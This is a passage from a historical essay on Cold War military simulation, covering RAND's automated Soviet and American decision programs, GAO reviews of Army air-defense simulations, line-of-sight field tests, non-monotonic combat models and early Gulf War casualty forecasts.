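The Pentagon had asked for ideas in 1979, after concluding that American analysis of nuclear strategy was too often shallow. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) names the sponsors as the Defense Nuclear Agency and the Pentagon's director of net assessment, Andrew Marshall, whose office compared American and Soviet military power. The sponsors valued human war games for including allies, differences between the two sides and the constant threat of nuclear weapons. But human games were slow, covered only one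 scenario and could not be repeated. Nobody could replay SIGMA II-64 with a different official as president to see whether the bombing would still fail. If programs replaced the human players, analysts could run a war many times and change one assumption each time. This also promised to meet Levine's objection that playing out a single scenario makes it seem probable.

### A game without players

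Red Agent and Blue Agent replaced the Soviet and American teams. Two more programs shared the control team's work. Scenario Agent determined what other countries would do, such as whether to let a superpower use their bases, and Force Agent tracked the armed forces and calculated the results of combat. A person could still take over any position, so an American team could test its strategy against Red Agent.

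Red Agent and Blue Agent ran the same code with different data. Jones, LaCasse and LaCasse (1983), in *The Mark II Red and Blue Agent Control Systems*, wrote that the shared program "knows nothing about strategy or national behaviors". (William Jones had defended crisis games against Levine in 1964.) All the strategy was in the data, and RAND wrote more than one set because nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave.

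The Soviet characters were called Ivan 1 and Ivan 2. Ivan 1 was somewhat adventurous and contemptuous of American resolve, while Ivan 2 was more cautious. Both would fight to keep the Soviet empire, which for Ivan 2 meant Eastern Europe and Mongolia, with Afghanistan and Yemen on the margin. Ivan 1 also included Angola, Ethiopia, Vietnam and Cuba. Both expected a major nuclear war to cause enormous destruction, though Ivan 1 thought some kind of victory was possible.

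In their summary, Jones and colleagues suggested that Ivan 2 "may approximate" a best estimate of Soviet behavior, but in a later chapter they treated him as simply the most likely case. They acknowledged that they had more to say about the programs' structure than about their basis in political or military science. They also contradicted themselves about the two American characters. In the summary, Sam 1 reacts quickly and decisively, but in the later chapter Sam 1 is cautious and Sam 2 is decisive. An analyst who relied on the wrong passage could have tested a plan against a cautious president while believing him to be decisive.

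Before acting, Red Agent could run a game within the game to predict the result, using its own assumptions about the United States. A contemptuous Ivan might invade Iran on the assumption that the US president was timid and his allies reluctant, then meet much stronger resistance than it had predicted. RAND's designers thought such mistakes were fundamental to real conflicts. Ivan and Sam could also follow different rules from each other, unlike TEMPER's nation-groups.

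### The nearest known case

Jones and his colleague James Gillogly built the first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981. Paul Davis became the center's director in late 1981, after serving as a Pentagon official. *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) described how the Red Agent worked.

An operator described the crisis by choosing a value for each of 15 descriptors, such as the location and level of the conflict. The program treated these values as the coordinates of a point in a 15-dimensional space. It then measured the straight-line distance from that point to each of several hundred stored situations, which were paired with sets of actions that RAND's staff had written in advance. It displayed the four closest situations, and the operator normally carried out the actions stored with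 the nearest one.

An invented example shows how much this method depends on the choice of scales. Suppose the program describes a crisis by the level of fighting, from 0 to 10, and the number of American divisions in the region. It has two stored cases and must select the Soviet Union's action in a new crisis.

| Situation | Level of fighting | American divisions | Soviet action |
|---|---|---|---|
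| Case A | 5 | 5 | Halt and offer a ceasefire |
| Case B | 1 | 2 | Send reinforcements and advance |
| New crisis | 4 | 3 | To be decided |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Case A differs from the new crisis by 1 level and 2 divisions, so its distance is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. Case B differs by 3 levels and 1 division, so its distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. Case A is nearer, so the Soviet Union offers a ceasefire.

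If the analyst counts brigades instead, at three to a division, the differences in American strength triple while the differences in the level of fighting stay the same. Case A's distance becomes √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1, and Case B's becomes √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. Case B is now nearer, so the Soviet Union advances even though the American force has not changed.

RAND had to set a scale for all 15 dimensions, and Davis called the scaling subjective. Someone had to decide how large a rise in the level of fighting equaled moving the war from Iran to Germany. Stockfisch had found the same problem in the firepower index.

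The method also assumed that similar situations call for similar actions. Each of the fifteen descriptors had at least five possible values, which gives more than 30 billion combinations. Many of these would make no sense, but a few hundred stored cases still had to represent a vast number of others. In a crisis, one difference can matter more than all the similarities. For example, two situations could match on fourteen descriptors and differ only in whether anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

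If the stored actions seemed inappropriate, the operator could write new ones, which the program saved as another case. This was a sensible way to fill gaps, but it gradually made the program's decisions resemble the operator's. An observer who found a decision plausible might therefore have been judging either the program or the last person to correct it.

The second version, finished by 1983, used 780 descriptors and a simpler test of similarity. It first searched for stored cases with fighting in the same places, then counted the remaining differences, giving each the same weight. A change in Luxembourg's military readiness therefore counted as much as the launch of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Equal weights are as much a judgment as any others, though they may look neutral. RAND limited the kinds of conflict it examined and later added an option to set the weights by hand.

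Davis judged the first Red Agent "essentially a black box". He thought its achievement was to show observers that a program could make decisions "rapidly and plausibly". That was enough to persuade the officials to explore the idea further.

### Rules that people could read

RAND also demonstrated a Scenario Agent in 1981 that worked differently. Its designers wrote its rules in ROSIE, a programming language that resembled English, so a user could see the rules behind a decision and change them on the spot. RAND then extended this approach to its automated American and Soviet decision-makers. It drew on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules from human specialists to difficult tasks such as diagnosing disease.

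*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) gives a simple example of a rule: "If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv". The rule makes this particular Ivan treat a NATO mobilization as warning of a general conventional war in Europe. An analyst who thinks a Soviet leader would see the mobilization as defensive can find that line, change it and run the game again. The first Red Agent would have shown the same analyst only which stored case was nearest.

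To create an Ivan, an analyst began with a short essay on the leader's view of the world, then filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons. Through further exercises, the analyst turned this picture into guiding principles and finally into many rules. During a game, the program assessed the situation, revised its assumptions about its opponent and chose how far to escalate. It then picked a war plan and tested it in a game within the game. If the plan failed, the program tried the next one on the analyst's pre-ranked list.

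That ranking could decide whether a simulated war went nuclear. Suppose American troops block the Soviet invasion of Iran, and Ivan's plan for a quick conventional victory fails its test. Davis and colleagues thought a leader who preferred to move in small steps would probably settle for partial gains. With a different ranking, the same program would escalate. SIGMA's control teams had made such judgments during play, whereas RAND's analysts wrote theirs down beforehand, so a critic could at least find them.

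Readable rules also made gaps in coverage easier to see than the nearest-case method did. The first Red Agent could always find a nearest case, even when it bore little resemblance to the current situation. RAND organized the later rules so that designers could see which situations the rules covered, and the program warned users when it had only very general guidance for a decision. It could not warn them about a rule that was specific but wrong.

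The project needed thousands of rules, which were also harder to understand together than individually. Davis complained that some colleagues were attached to techniques that were "transparent line-by-line but opaque as a whole". Some important values received little attention. One table in the 1986 report specified which Soviet commanders could use nuclear weapons. In that example, Ivan authorized the global command and the commander facing NATO's central front to use them once the war reached a demonstrative nuclear strike in Europe. Davis and colleagues called the example debatable, and they expected most rule-writers to copy such settings from a standard file after "only a casual review", much as handbook writers had passed down the Army's rates of advance.

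### Substitutes for validation

Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, described RAND's subject as one with "no body of acknowledged experts or experimental data". Designers of an expert system for diagnosing disease, by contrast, can interview doctors and compare the program's diagnoses with laboratory results.

Davis and colleagues therefore proposed five tests for their prototypes instead of trying to validate them in the usual sense. The first was mainly verification that the programs ran quickly and without errors, gave proper explanations and were easy to change. The others were whether the programs usually performed as well as experienced human control teams, considered the factors that senior policymakers thought important, made decisions in a style that reviewers found comfortable and reasonably realistic, and helped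 analysts find the assumptions behind a disagreement.

They believed that the prototypes had already passed the last three tests. They based this on several small seminar games and on watching government war games, and called their conclusions "inherently and unabashedly subjective". They attributed the success partly to human teams discussing escalation with much less sophistication than people often assume, which made matching the teams easier but less reassuring. Comparing the programs' decisions with those of human teams would have been a harder test. The 1986 report mentions encouraging early signs but leaves rigorous experiments for later.

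Several of these tests depend on whether reviewers find a decision plausible. This helps catch absurd decisions, but it cannot separate a correct forecast from a mistake the reviewers share. In September 1962, American intelligence judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba, although some had already arrived. Reviewers would probably have called a Red Agent unrealistic if it had sent them there. If reviewers correct every decision that surprises them, the program can't alert them to moves they don't expect.

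Explanations are a better basis for trust because people can use them to examine a decision before they know how it turns out. They were also unusually reliable in this kind of program. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) described rules that people could read and the computer could run, so the rule an analyst read was the one that had produced the decision. Nobody can assume the same about the reasons a language model gives when it plays a national leader. But an accurate account of a program's reasoning is not evidence of how a Soviet leader would reason.

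One of Ivan 1's instructions from 1983 covers a scenario in which nuclear war has begun in Europe and American weapons have hit missile and bomber bases in the western Soviet Union. Red Agent predicts the result of an attack on American nuclear forces, assuming that the United States launches its own attack in full. It then compares how many weapons capable of destroying hardened targets each side would have left. Red Agent starts a general nuclear war if the Soviet Union would have more, and otherwise continues the war in Europe.

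The instruction came with a written rationale, which said that Ivan 1 had never wanted this war but believed that "even undesired wars must be fought and won". That reasoning is easy to follow, but Jones and colleagues warned that they did not believe Soviet leaders would calculate a ratio of surviving weapons at that moment. The calculation stood in for the staff studies those leaders would have read before the war. Jones and colleagues were candid about the program's reasoning and its limits, but neither the rationale nor the warning gave any reason to think that the ratio would decide the matter in Moscow.

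Running many scenarios was the most valuable of the three substitutes. If a plan for defending Iran works against Ivan 2 but fails against Ivan 1, officials learn that it depends on Soviet caution. They can then look for a plan that works against both, without deciding which Ivan is more realistic. Davis and colleagues also had a good answer to critics who thought Soviet decisions were too uncertain to model. An analyst who refuses to model the opponent's behavior still makes assumptions about it, and those hidden assumptions may be wrong.

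American analysts wrote all the Ivans, the automated Soviet decision-makers, and the actual Soviet leader might resemble none of them. Davis and colleagues called it "an article of faith" that a stable and rational leadership would behave in consistent patterns, so that a few characters could cover the important possibilities. If that was false, running more games would not have revealed it. A plan might also succeed in 90 games out of 100 because an analyst had written nine cautious Ivans and one reckless one. Running multiple scenarios could therefore expose a fragile plan, but the share of successful games did not give the probability that a plan would work.

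### How the Pentagon used the system

The automated leaders were slow to reach practical use. In 1982 RAND ran illustrative experiments that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia and ended in intercontinental nuclear war, but people often had to intervene. Two years later Davis reported that the full game ran, though it still had far too few war plans and rules for national leaders. By April 1986 the newer models of national leaders had not yet contributed to any applied study.

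By then RAND was distributing the whole system, which it renamed the RAND Strategy Assessment System. RAND's *Sam and Ivan* provided information in response to an article published in Jane's Defence Weekly on February 6, 1988. The Naval Postgraduate School had a copy of the system by that summer. In *Naval Model Priorities for the RAND Strategy Assessment System*, Channell presented the school's requests concerning the naval models to a working group that met in Washington in August.

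In June 1988 Davis told a workshop at the National Defense University what RAND had learned from building automated Soviet decision-makers. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) gives two examples of how the models were used. One examined flexible response, NATO's policy of choosing its reply to an attack from a range of options that included nuclear weapons. Davis argued that the rigor needed to write the models' rules could change basic ideas about escalation. The other compared Soviet strategies for attacking central Europe. Most combat simulations left the Soviet strategy implicit in their data, but the new models let analysts vary it, and the choice of strategy proved critical to the results.

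The second example needed programs that represented field commanders rather than the Politburo. The commanders' choices included how many main lines of attack to use and where to put them. *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* (Davis and Howe, 1990) described these programs as a remedy for studies that compared weapons and neglected strategy. Analysts could also investigate a disagreement about where an army would attack more easily than one about when a leader would start a nuclear war, because they could study terrain, roads and Soviet exercises.

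The Joint Staff adopted the system for assessing military forces. Howe, Shlapak and Jones (1991), in *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies*, found it valuable for many of these assessments. They also set out to show that they could calibrate its output to the models and games the staff already used. This made the new system easier to adopt, but if the old models were wrong, calibration would have reproduced their errors. In the same year, Davis and a colleague, Donald Blumenthal, criticized the weak foundations of military models in general.

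These accounts suggest that the combat and field-command models were used more than the automated national leaders, although they don't include counts of the studies that relied on each. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* supports that impression by summarizing a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith. Keith concluded that officials and military staff abandoned the Sams and Ivans as practical decision-making tools because the rules governing them became too opaque to interpret or control.

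RAND had designed the rules to prevent that. In 1986 Davis and colleagues wrote that analysts with only modest programming skills could read the important rules and make significant changes. Both accounts can be true, because a user could understand every line about strategic warning and still not know how those lines would interact with thousands of others. The designers also had the essays and decision trees behind the rules, and years of practice in relating them to the code. A staff officer with a deadline had much less material and experience to draw on. Even an officer who fully understood the rules would have lacked evidence that Ivan's decisions resembled those of a Soviet leader.

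Davis returned to the subject three decades later with Paul Bracken, who had reviewed the 1986 report before publication. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022), considered newer forms of AI for conflicts between heavily armed states. They wanted AI to help people in war games, and the programs in simulations, account for how an adversary might see a crisis when working from uncertain or mistaken information. They also wanted it to represent both the risk of a catastrophe with no winner and the possibility that one side might gain something meaningful. A program that left out the possible gain could fail to account for why a leader might take the risk.

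These aims closely resemble the original reasons for having several Ivans, each capable of misjudging Sam. Davis and Bracken proposed using families of models and games, with decision aids that drew on theory, history, simulation and earlier war games. Used this way, an AI system can be helpful even if it can't predict what an adversary will do, because it can suggest a possibility that the players missed. Its users would still need other evidence to judge how likely that possibility was.

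## Attempts to set a standard for trusting models, 1987 to 1992

Nobody could compare Ivan's decisions with those of a real Soviet leader in a nuclear crisis. Simulations of weapons are easier to check, because soldiers can fire the real weapons at targets and count the hits. The GAO (1987) reviewed three Army simulations of antiaircraft weapons, mainly to show that outsiders could systematically assess how much confidence a simulation deserved.

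The Army had used two of the simulations, ADAGE and Carmonette, to study the DIVAD, or Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis. The Pentagon had authorized 146 of these guns before it cancelled the program in August 1985. The third simulation, COMO III, covered the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile.

### The GAO's fourteen factors

The GAO drew up 14 factors that affect a simulation's credibility, in three groups:

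- **Theory, design and data (seven factors).** Does this type of model suit the question? Does it measure what the weapon is for? How well does it represent the weapon's performance, its immediate surroundings and the wider battle? Are the mathematics appropriate, and where did the input data come from?
- **Match with the real world (four factors).** Is there evidence of verification, sensitivity analysis and validation? Did the analysts run the program often enough for the results to be representative?
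- **Management (three factors).** Does an organization control changes to the program? Can users get adequate documentation? Do reports disclose the simulation's strengths and weaknesses?

The GAO did not weight the factors or combine them into a score. A single score would have hidden the most useful information, since a good manual cannot make up for simulating the wrong kind of battle. The table gives the GAO's findings on seven of the factors.

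| Factor | ADAGE (DIVAD) | Carmonette (DIVAD) | COMO III (Stinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the question | Yes, built to compare air defenses | Poorly, built for small ground battles | Yes, but has no ground battle |
| Input data | Some outdated, some results implausible | Mostly appropriate, some disputed | Mostly appropriate |
| Verification | No record | No record | No record |
| Number of runs | 500 per case in the first stage | Usually 10 per scenario | One per scenario |
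| Sensitivity analysis | Good | Good | Useful, but limited by single runs |
| Validation for this weapon | No comparison with tests | No comparison with tests | No comparison with tests |
| Documentation | Good up to 1978 | Poor | Good |

Carmonette was about 30 years old and simulated a battalion's fight lasting roughly 25 minutes. The Army planned to defend a division with 36 DIVAD guns, but Carmonette's battle included only four. Ten runs were usually enough to estimate each side's total losses, but the number of aircraft the DIVAD shot down, which mattered most to anyone buying it, varied much more between runs. In several scenarios the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differed, was at least as large as the average. If both were three aircraft, the average from ten runs would be uncertain by about one aircraft either way, or a third of the result.

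ADAGE had the opposite problem. Its first stage simulated one weapon against one aircraft many times, which gave very stable kill probabilities. Its second stage used those probabilities to calculate the results of raids over several days, and the GAO thought this could seriously misrepresent attacks by many aircraft at once. More runs of the first stage would not have corrected this, because each run included only one aircraft. Suppose a gun shoots down half the aircraft it engages. It would shoot down an average of two out of four aircraft that arrived one at a time, but only 0.5 if all four arrived together and it had time to engage just one.

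The Army regarded Carmonette as a check on ADAGE. In 1984, analysts gave the two programs similar inputs and battles of similar size, and the results were reasonably close. The results diverged again in 1985, and nobody could identify the cause because Carmonette's staff had made several changes at once.

A comparison of COMO III with the Air Force's SORTIE model went better. In 1980 the Army and the Air Force found that the two models gave very different estimates of aircraft losses, but the models agreed once both staffs adopted the same assumptions. Most of the difference had come from estimates of how effective the weapons were and how the aircraft would attack. Differing inputs had similarly divided the witnesses in the 1969 missile-defense hearings. The GAO thought such agreement could make models slightly more credible, although it cannot show that the shared inputs are right.

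The GAO concluded that officials would be imprudent to use any of the three simulations directly in major purchases until the simulations' weaknesses were corrected, but it considered them useful for exploring possible problems with a weapon. The Pentagon objected that a simulation's quality also depends on the people who run it, the data they choose and how they apply it. The GAO answered that its factors already covered these points.

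The GAO also recommended that the Pentagon explore requiring every report of a simulation's results to include a statement about validation. For these three simulations, one sentence could have told officials that nobody had compared the results with tests of the weapon in question. The Pentagon agreed, but *DOD Simulations* (1987), the GAO's summary of the review, lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented, explaining only that the Pentagon was revising all its guidance on buying weapons. The Army also never made the recommended repairs to ADAGE and Carmonette, because it stopped using both simulations.

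### Measuring lines of sight in California

The Army had already tried to check Carmonette's calculation of lines of sight against measurements. Almost everything in a simulated tank battle depends on lines of sight, because a crew cannot aim at a tank it cannot see. *TETAM Model Verification Study* (Christensen, Statz and colleagues, 1976) compared the lines of sight computed by Carmonette and two similar models, DYNTACS and IUA, with those that soldiers had observed at Hunter Liggett, a military reservation in California.

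In the autumn of 1972, teams had marked attack routes with a stake about every 25 meters and put colored panels at 36 positions for antitank missiles. At each stake, one person looked for the panels with a telescope or binoculars, using a stepladder to reach the height of a vehicle, while another recorded the results on punched cards. Each set of routes had at least 1,500 stakes, so the teams checked more than 50,000 lines of sight for each combination of heights.

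The analysts found serious disagreement, though they had expected minor differences and had planned to move on quickly to how crews detect targets. A second volume, by Christensen and Arendt (1976), describes how the analysts then revised DYNTACS and IUA. The agency that ran Carmonette had stopped supporting the study by then, so Carmonette stayed as it was. The table shows the percentage of lines of sight that were open.

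| | First site, direct routes | First site, sheltered routes | Second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the field | 29 | 25 | 18 |
| Carmonette | 37 | 35 | 45 |
| DYNTACS, original | 49 | 48 | 61 |
| DYNTACS, revised | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| IUA, original | 42 | 34 | 19 |
| IUA, revised | 27 | 24 | 18 |

Carmonette's 45 percent came from terrain data that the analysts knew to be poor, so the first site was the fairer test. There, Carmonette substantially overstated visibility for more than half of the missile positions. It also calculated that a crew at one position could see none of the stakes on the direct routes, when 45 percent of them were in clear view.

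Such errors could change who won a simulated battle. Suppose a missile crew needs 25 seconds to find a tank and fire, and the missile then takes 10 seconds to fly 2,000 meters. The crew has to keep the tank in view throughout, and a tank moving at 3.5 meters per second covers about 120 meters in that time. All three original models had far too few stretches of visible route shorter than 200 meters and far too many longer than 800, so simulated missile crews got chances to fire that they would not have had on the real terrain.

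The revisions to DYNTACS show how a small assumption can cause a large error. The program could treat a wood as solid or ignore it, but many of the woods at Hunter Liggett consisted of large, scattered trees. The analysts replaced this choice with a formula:

chance of seeing through a wood = e^(−2RLD)

Here R is the radius of a tree, L is the distance that the line of sight travels through the wood, and D is the number of trees per square meter. A tree blocks the view if its center lies within R of the line on either side, so the formula gives the chance that a strip 2R wide and L long contains no tree centers. If the trees are 2 meters in radius, there are 10 to the hectare, and the line crosses 200 meters of wood, the strip covers 800 square meters and contains 0.8 tree centers on average. The chance of a clear view is then e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent, whereas the original program would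 have made it either zero or 100 percent.

The table also shows why an accurate total can mislead. At the second site, the original IUA calculated that 19 percent of lines were open, almost exactly the measured figure. But it understated visibility on four of the ten routes and overstated it on four others, and the errors cancelled out. If the analysts had compared only the totals, they would have passed a model that was wrong on eight of the ten routes.

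The revised models' close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts compared the models on the same hills they had used to improve them. An out-of-sample test would have required different terrain. The field data also contained errors of unknown size. Christensen and Arendt judged the revised DYNTACS and IUA good enough for the study to continue, but they would not have relied on any of the models where the exact terrain was critical. The work on lines of sight had used so many resources that the Army dropped the planned study of detection.

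### The base of sand

In December 1989, a small group from RAND and two other American laboratories met to discuss the state of military modeling. All of them had built and used such models. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) developed the group's discussions into an argument that the Pentagon's whole approach to combat models was "fatally flawed". Davis was the RAND analyst who had directed the work on Sam and Ivan.

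The Pentagon was spending heavily on connecting models so that commanders in different places could train in the same simulated war. Davis and Blumenthal thought it gave far too little attention to whether the models' contents were true. Better connections would not fix this, since a network can pass on a wrong rate of advance as easily as a correct one. The end of the Cold War made the problem more urgent because the standard scenarios of a Soviet attack on West Germany or Iran had become obsolete, and planners had to prepare for many possible wars in new places.

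Davis and Blumenthal traced the weakness to several causes, including poor methods and software. They emphasized the lack of an active science of war that would develop theories and test them against history, experiments and officers' experience. Historians, modelers and war planners seldom worked together, and no national office was responsible for changing that.

Davis and Blumenthal also wanted the Pentagon to distinguish research models from application models. A research model collects what people know about a subject, including rival theories and the evidence for each. An application model is a simpler tool for a particular decision. For example, a research model of tank combat might include both of Lanchester's laws and the battles that support or contradict them, while an application model might use one law to compare two tanks. Officials tended to pay only for application models,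 so knowledge did not accumulate from one study to the next. They wanted people to stop treating models of either kind as "answer machines".

They proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor journals, textbooks, historical research and comparisons between models. It would encourage several groups to work on the same problem, even if that meant some duplication. In 1980 the GAO had instead wanted the armed services to share models and data, but rival models are more likely to expose an assumption that everyone has copied.

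Davis and Blumenthal wanted the office that sponsored a study to decide whether its model was suitable. This was a weakness in their proposal, because sponsors often hope for a particular answer, and the GAO's 1973 survey had found that many models went without independent review when such decisions were left to the people involved. The new office would at least have published tests and disagreements, making a poor choice easier to criticize.

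Some years later, when the Pentagon was designing its next generation of models, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complained in *Combat Modeling Issues* that people still too often argued by attaching labels such as "attrition" or "deterministic" to models.

### When a larger army loses

Many modelers accepted that they could not predict how a war would go but thought they could still tell which of two forces would do better. Adams had defended the Air Battle Model this way in 1958. In 1991 three RAND researchers, including James Gillogly, who had helped build the first Red Agent, found a problem with even this modest claim.

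In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1991), Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa used a simple combat model to show that strengthening one side could make its result worse. A model is monotonic if more combat power for one side always produces an outcome at least as good for that side. The 1997 journal version, published under the same title, points out that a model must be monotonic for analysts to use it to compare forces. Dewar and colleagues found that their model was often non-monotonic when its commanders decided whether to send reinforcements based on the state of the battle.

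An invented example shows how this can happen. Red starts with 100 units and has no reserve. Each week, each side loses units equal to 20 percent of the enemy's strength at the start of that week. Blue has a reserve of 36 units, which enters the battle at the start of the first week in which Red outnumbers Blue by at least 1.5 to 1. Once Blue has committed its reserve, the larger side always wins, because it inflicts more losses than it suffers.

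| Blue's starting strength | Red's initial advantage | When the reserve enters | Strengths after it enters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1.52 to 1 | At once | Blue 102, Red 100 | Blue |
| 68 | 1.47 to 1 | After a week | Blue 84, Red 86.4 | Red |
| 72 | 1.39 to 1 | After a week | Blue 88, Red 85.6 | Blue |

If Blue starts with 66 units, it is weak enough to call its reserve immediately. With 68, Red's advantage is just below 1.5 to 1, so Blue waits to call it. In the first week Blue falls from 68 to 48 units and Red from 100 to 86.4. The reserve then brings Blue up to 84, which is too few. With 72 units, Blue also waits, but it is strong enough to survive the delay.

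An analyst who ran only the first two cases would conclude that buying two more units loses the war, while one who ran only the first and third would see no difference. Both would have done a sensitivity analysis, and the program would have had no errors for verification to find. To discover the pattern, they would have to run the model across the whole range of Blue's strength.

The pattern is easy to trace in this example because there is only one rule for reinforcements. Dewar and colleagues found that reversals could be widespread in their model and linked them to mathematical chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outcomes no longer resemble each other. They also showed that larger and more complex models could produce reversals. Analysts could not test every range in a program with as many inputs as IDAGAM.

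A possible remedy is to add randomness to the model and average many runs. If the reserve sometimes arrived early and sometimes late, the sharp reversal between 66 and 68 units would become more gradual. But Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, showed that the results can depend substantially on where a modeler adds randomness and how much, so the modeler has to judge that too.

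A reversal may also be realistic, since a general who feels safe may hold back troops too long, when one with a slightly weaker force would have called for help in time. But a model's user cannot tell whether a reversal reflects how commanders behave or only the designer's choice of 1.5 instead of 1.4 as the threshold. At 1.4, Blue would have called the reserve at once with its 68 units and won.

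### Hodges's uses for a bad model

If most combat models cannot predict a war or reliably compare two forces, officials might reasonably ask why they should pay for them. The RAND statistician Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, offered an answer. By a bad model he meant one that data contradict, one that is grossly implausible in some respect, or one that is simply conjecture because the data are missing or ambiguous. He thought most combat models qualified, but that people could still use them legitimately in six ways:

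- **Bookkeeping.** A program can organize large amounts of data or give people a reason to record data carefully. An Air Force repair-scheduling program called DRIVE produced useful displays of where spare parts were, whether or not its schedules were any good.
- **Running an automatic system.** DRIVE assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of records show. That does not matter if depots using it repair the right parts in time.
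- **Arguing from an unfavorable case.** If a policy succeeds even under assumptions that count against it, it should also succeed in the real world.
- **Helping people think.** A model can suggest questions or reveal that two beliefs conflict.
- **Selling an idea.** The model only illustrates the idea, so the case for it has to rest on other grounds.
- **Training.** Designers may depart from reality on purpose to encourage a particular behavior.

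Each use requires a different test. To test the repair system, managers have to measure what happens at real depots, because parts in the system's own model fail as predictably as the program assumes.

The third use is the most relevant to strategic advice because it allows a bad model to support a conclusion about the world. One of Hodges's colleagues defended JANUS, a combat simulation, by saying that it "limits the bullshit" from people promoting exotic weapons. In JANUS such weapons work as advertised, so a weapon that performs poorly there will probably do worse in a real war. Success in JANUS doesn't show that a weapon would succeed in a real war, where it may still fail in mud or smoke.

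An analyst who argues this way needs evidence from outside the model that reality differs from it in the direction that helps the argument. This is harder to show when the model contains many doubtful assumptions, since some may favor the weapon and others may count against it. Non-monotonic results make it harder still, because worse conditions for one side no longer guarantee a worse outcome for that side.

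Hodges argued that a bad model can give insight only into its own assumptions, although modelers often claim insight as a benefit of their models. The user may go on to learn something about the world, but not from the model. By this standard, Ivan's attack on Iran could prompt an analyst to ask whether Soviet leaders would underestimate American resolve, but it could not help answer the question.

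In 1992 Hodges and James Dewar, who had worked on the non-monotonic model, argued that people can validate a model for prediction only if they can observe the situation it represents and that situation is stable, so that what they learn from past cases applies to the next one. An artillery shell's flight meets both conditions. A war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact met neither, since it had never happened and each side kept changing its weapons and plans. Some parts of such a war, such as the terrain, could still meet both, since hills like those at Hunter Liggett stay in place and anyone can observe them again.

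### Accreditation

When the GAO closed its recommendations, it noted that the Army was setting up a program to require accreditation of simulations. In 1996 the Pentagon issued a department-wide instruction on verification, validation and accreditation, and the current version dates from 2024.

There is a strong case for tying approval to a purpose, as accreditation does. The GAO's *Guidelines for Model Evaluation* (1979) had warned that a model could be satisfactory for one objective and "strikingly unsatisfactory for another". For example, a crude representation of a missile's guidance may be good enough for studying a large battle but useless for deciding whether the guidance works. Carmonette was a poor choice for evaluating the DIVAD but might have been reasonable for comparing tanks and infantry in a short fight, so approving or rejecting it for every use would have been a mistake.

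Judging a model by its purpose also means comparing it with the alternatives. According to the 1979 guidelines, a model with serious faults may still be the best tool available, and a good model may be less useful than an expert's opinion.

Critics feared that accreditation would turn into paperwork. Davis and Blumenthal predicted that centralizing it would lead to "bureaucratic mischief", and thought that even the word "validation" could suggest more certainty than a science of war can offer. In 1979 the GAO had distinguished evaluation, which identifies a model's strengths and weaknesses, from certification, which guarantees that its results are accurate enough for a particular application. The GAO considered certification unattainable for large models. A busy official who sees that a model has been accredited could easily mistake that approval for a guarantee.

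The Army's experience in the 1980s gives some support to the critics. A 1982 regulation made one agency responsible for each model and restricted changes by others. But at a 1984 workshop, the Army's own analysts reported that agencies were changing models without audits or documentation. They also found that the groups meant to oversee studies had too many members, reviewed the work superficially and were not ultimately responsible for its quality. The GAO found that the Army's guidance dealt mostly with management and included little on how to evaluate a model technically. An agency could therefore follow the rules without comparing any of a model's results with a test.

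Approval can also become outdated. Under the 1979 guidelines, evaluators were supposed to record which version of a model they had examined, because developers often keep changing a model during the review. Carmonette's results diverged from ADAGE's within about a year, so an approval based on the first comparison would have applied to a program the Army no longer ran.

Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on how precisely officials describe its purpose. Almost any of the Army's programs could have qualified if the stated purpose had been "to support air defense studies". But if the purpose had been to estimate, within 10 percent, how many aircraft four DIVAD guns would shoot down in a 25-minute battle, reviewers could have rejected Carmonette using its own output, because ten runs left an uncertainty of about 30 percent or more in several scenarios.

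## The Gulf War of 1991 as a test of the forecasts

Theater models most lacked a new war to compare them with, and accreditation could not supply one. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on August 2, 1990, created the chance for such a comparison. Over the next six months, analysts forecast how many American casualties (dead and wounded together) there would be in a war to drive the Iraqis out. Several used models or scoring systems developed for a war in Europe, so the result would be an out-of-sample test.

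An American-led coalition began bombing on January 17, 1991, and attacked on the ground on February 24. The ground war lasted four days. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) gives the official American losses as 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, a total of 615. Another 235 Americans died from non-hostile causes, which a forecast of combat losses doesn't cover.

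### The forecasts

The first widely quoted figure appeared in early September 1990, when a news magazine reported that the Joint Chiefs and the National Security Council expected 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016), the press traced this estimate to Pentagon computer models. The institute thinks such early estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and a Marine force. The government later chose a larger attack around the Iraqi flank, but in December the medical staff of Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly still expected 20,000 casualties.

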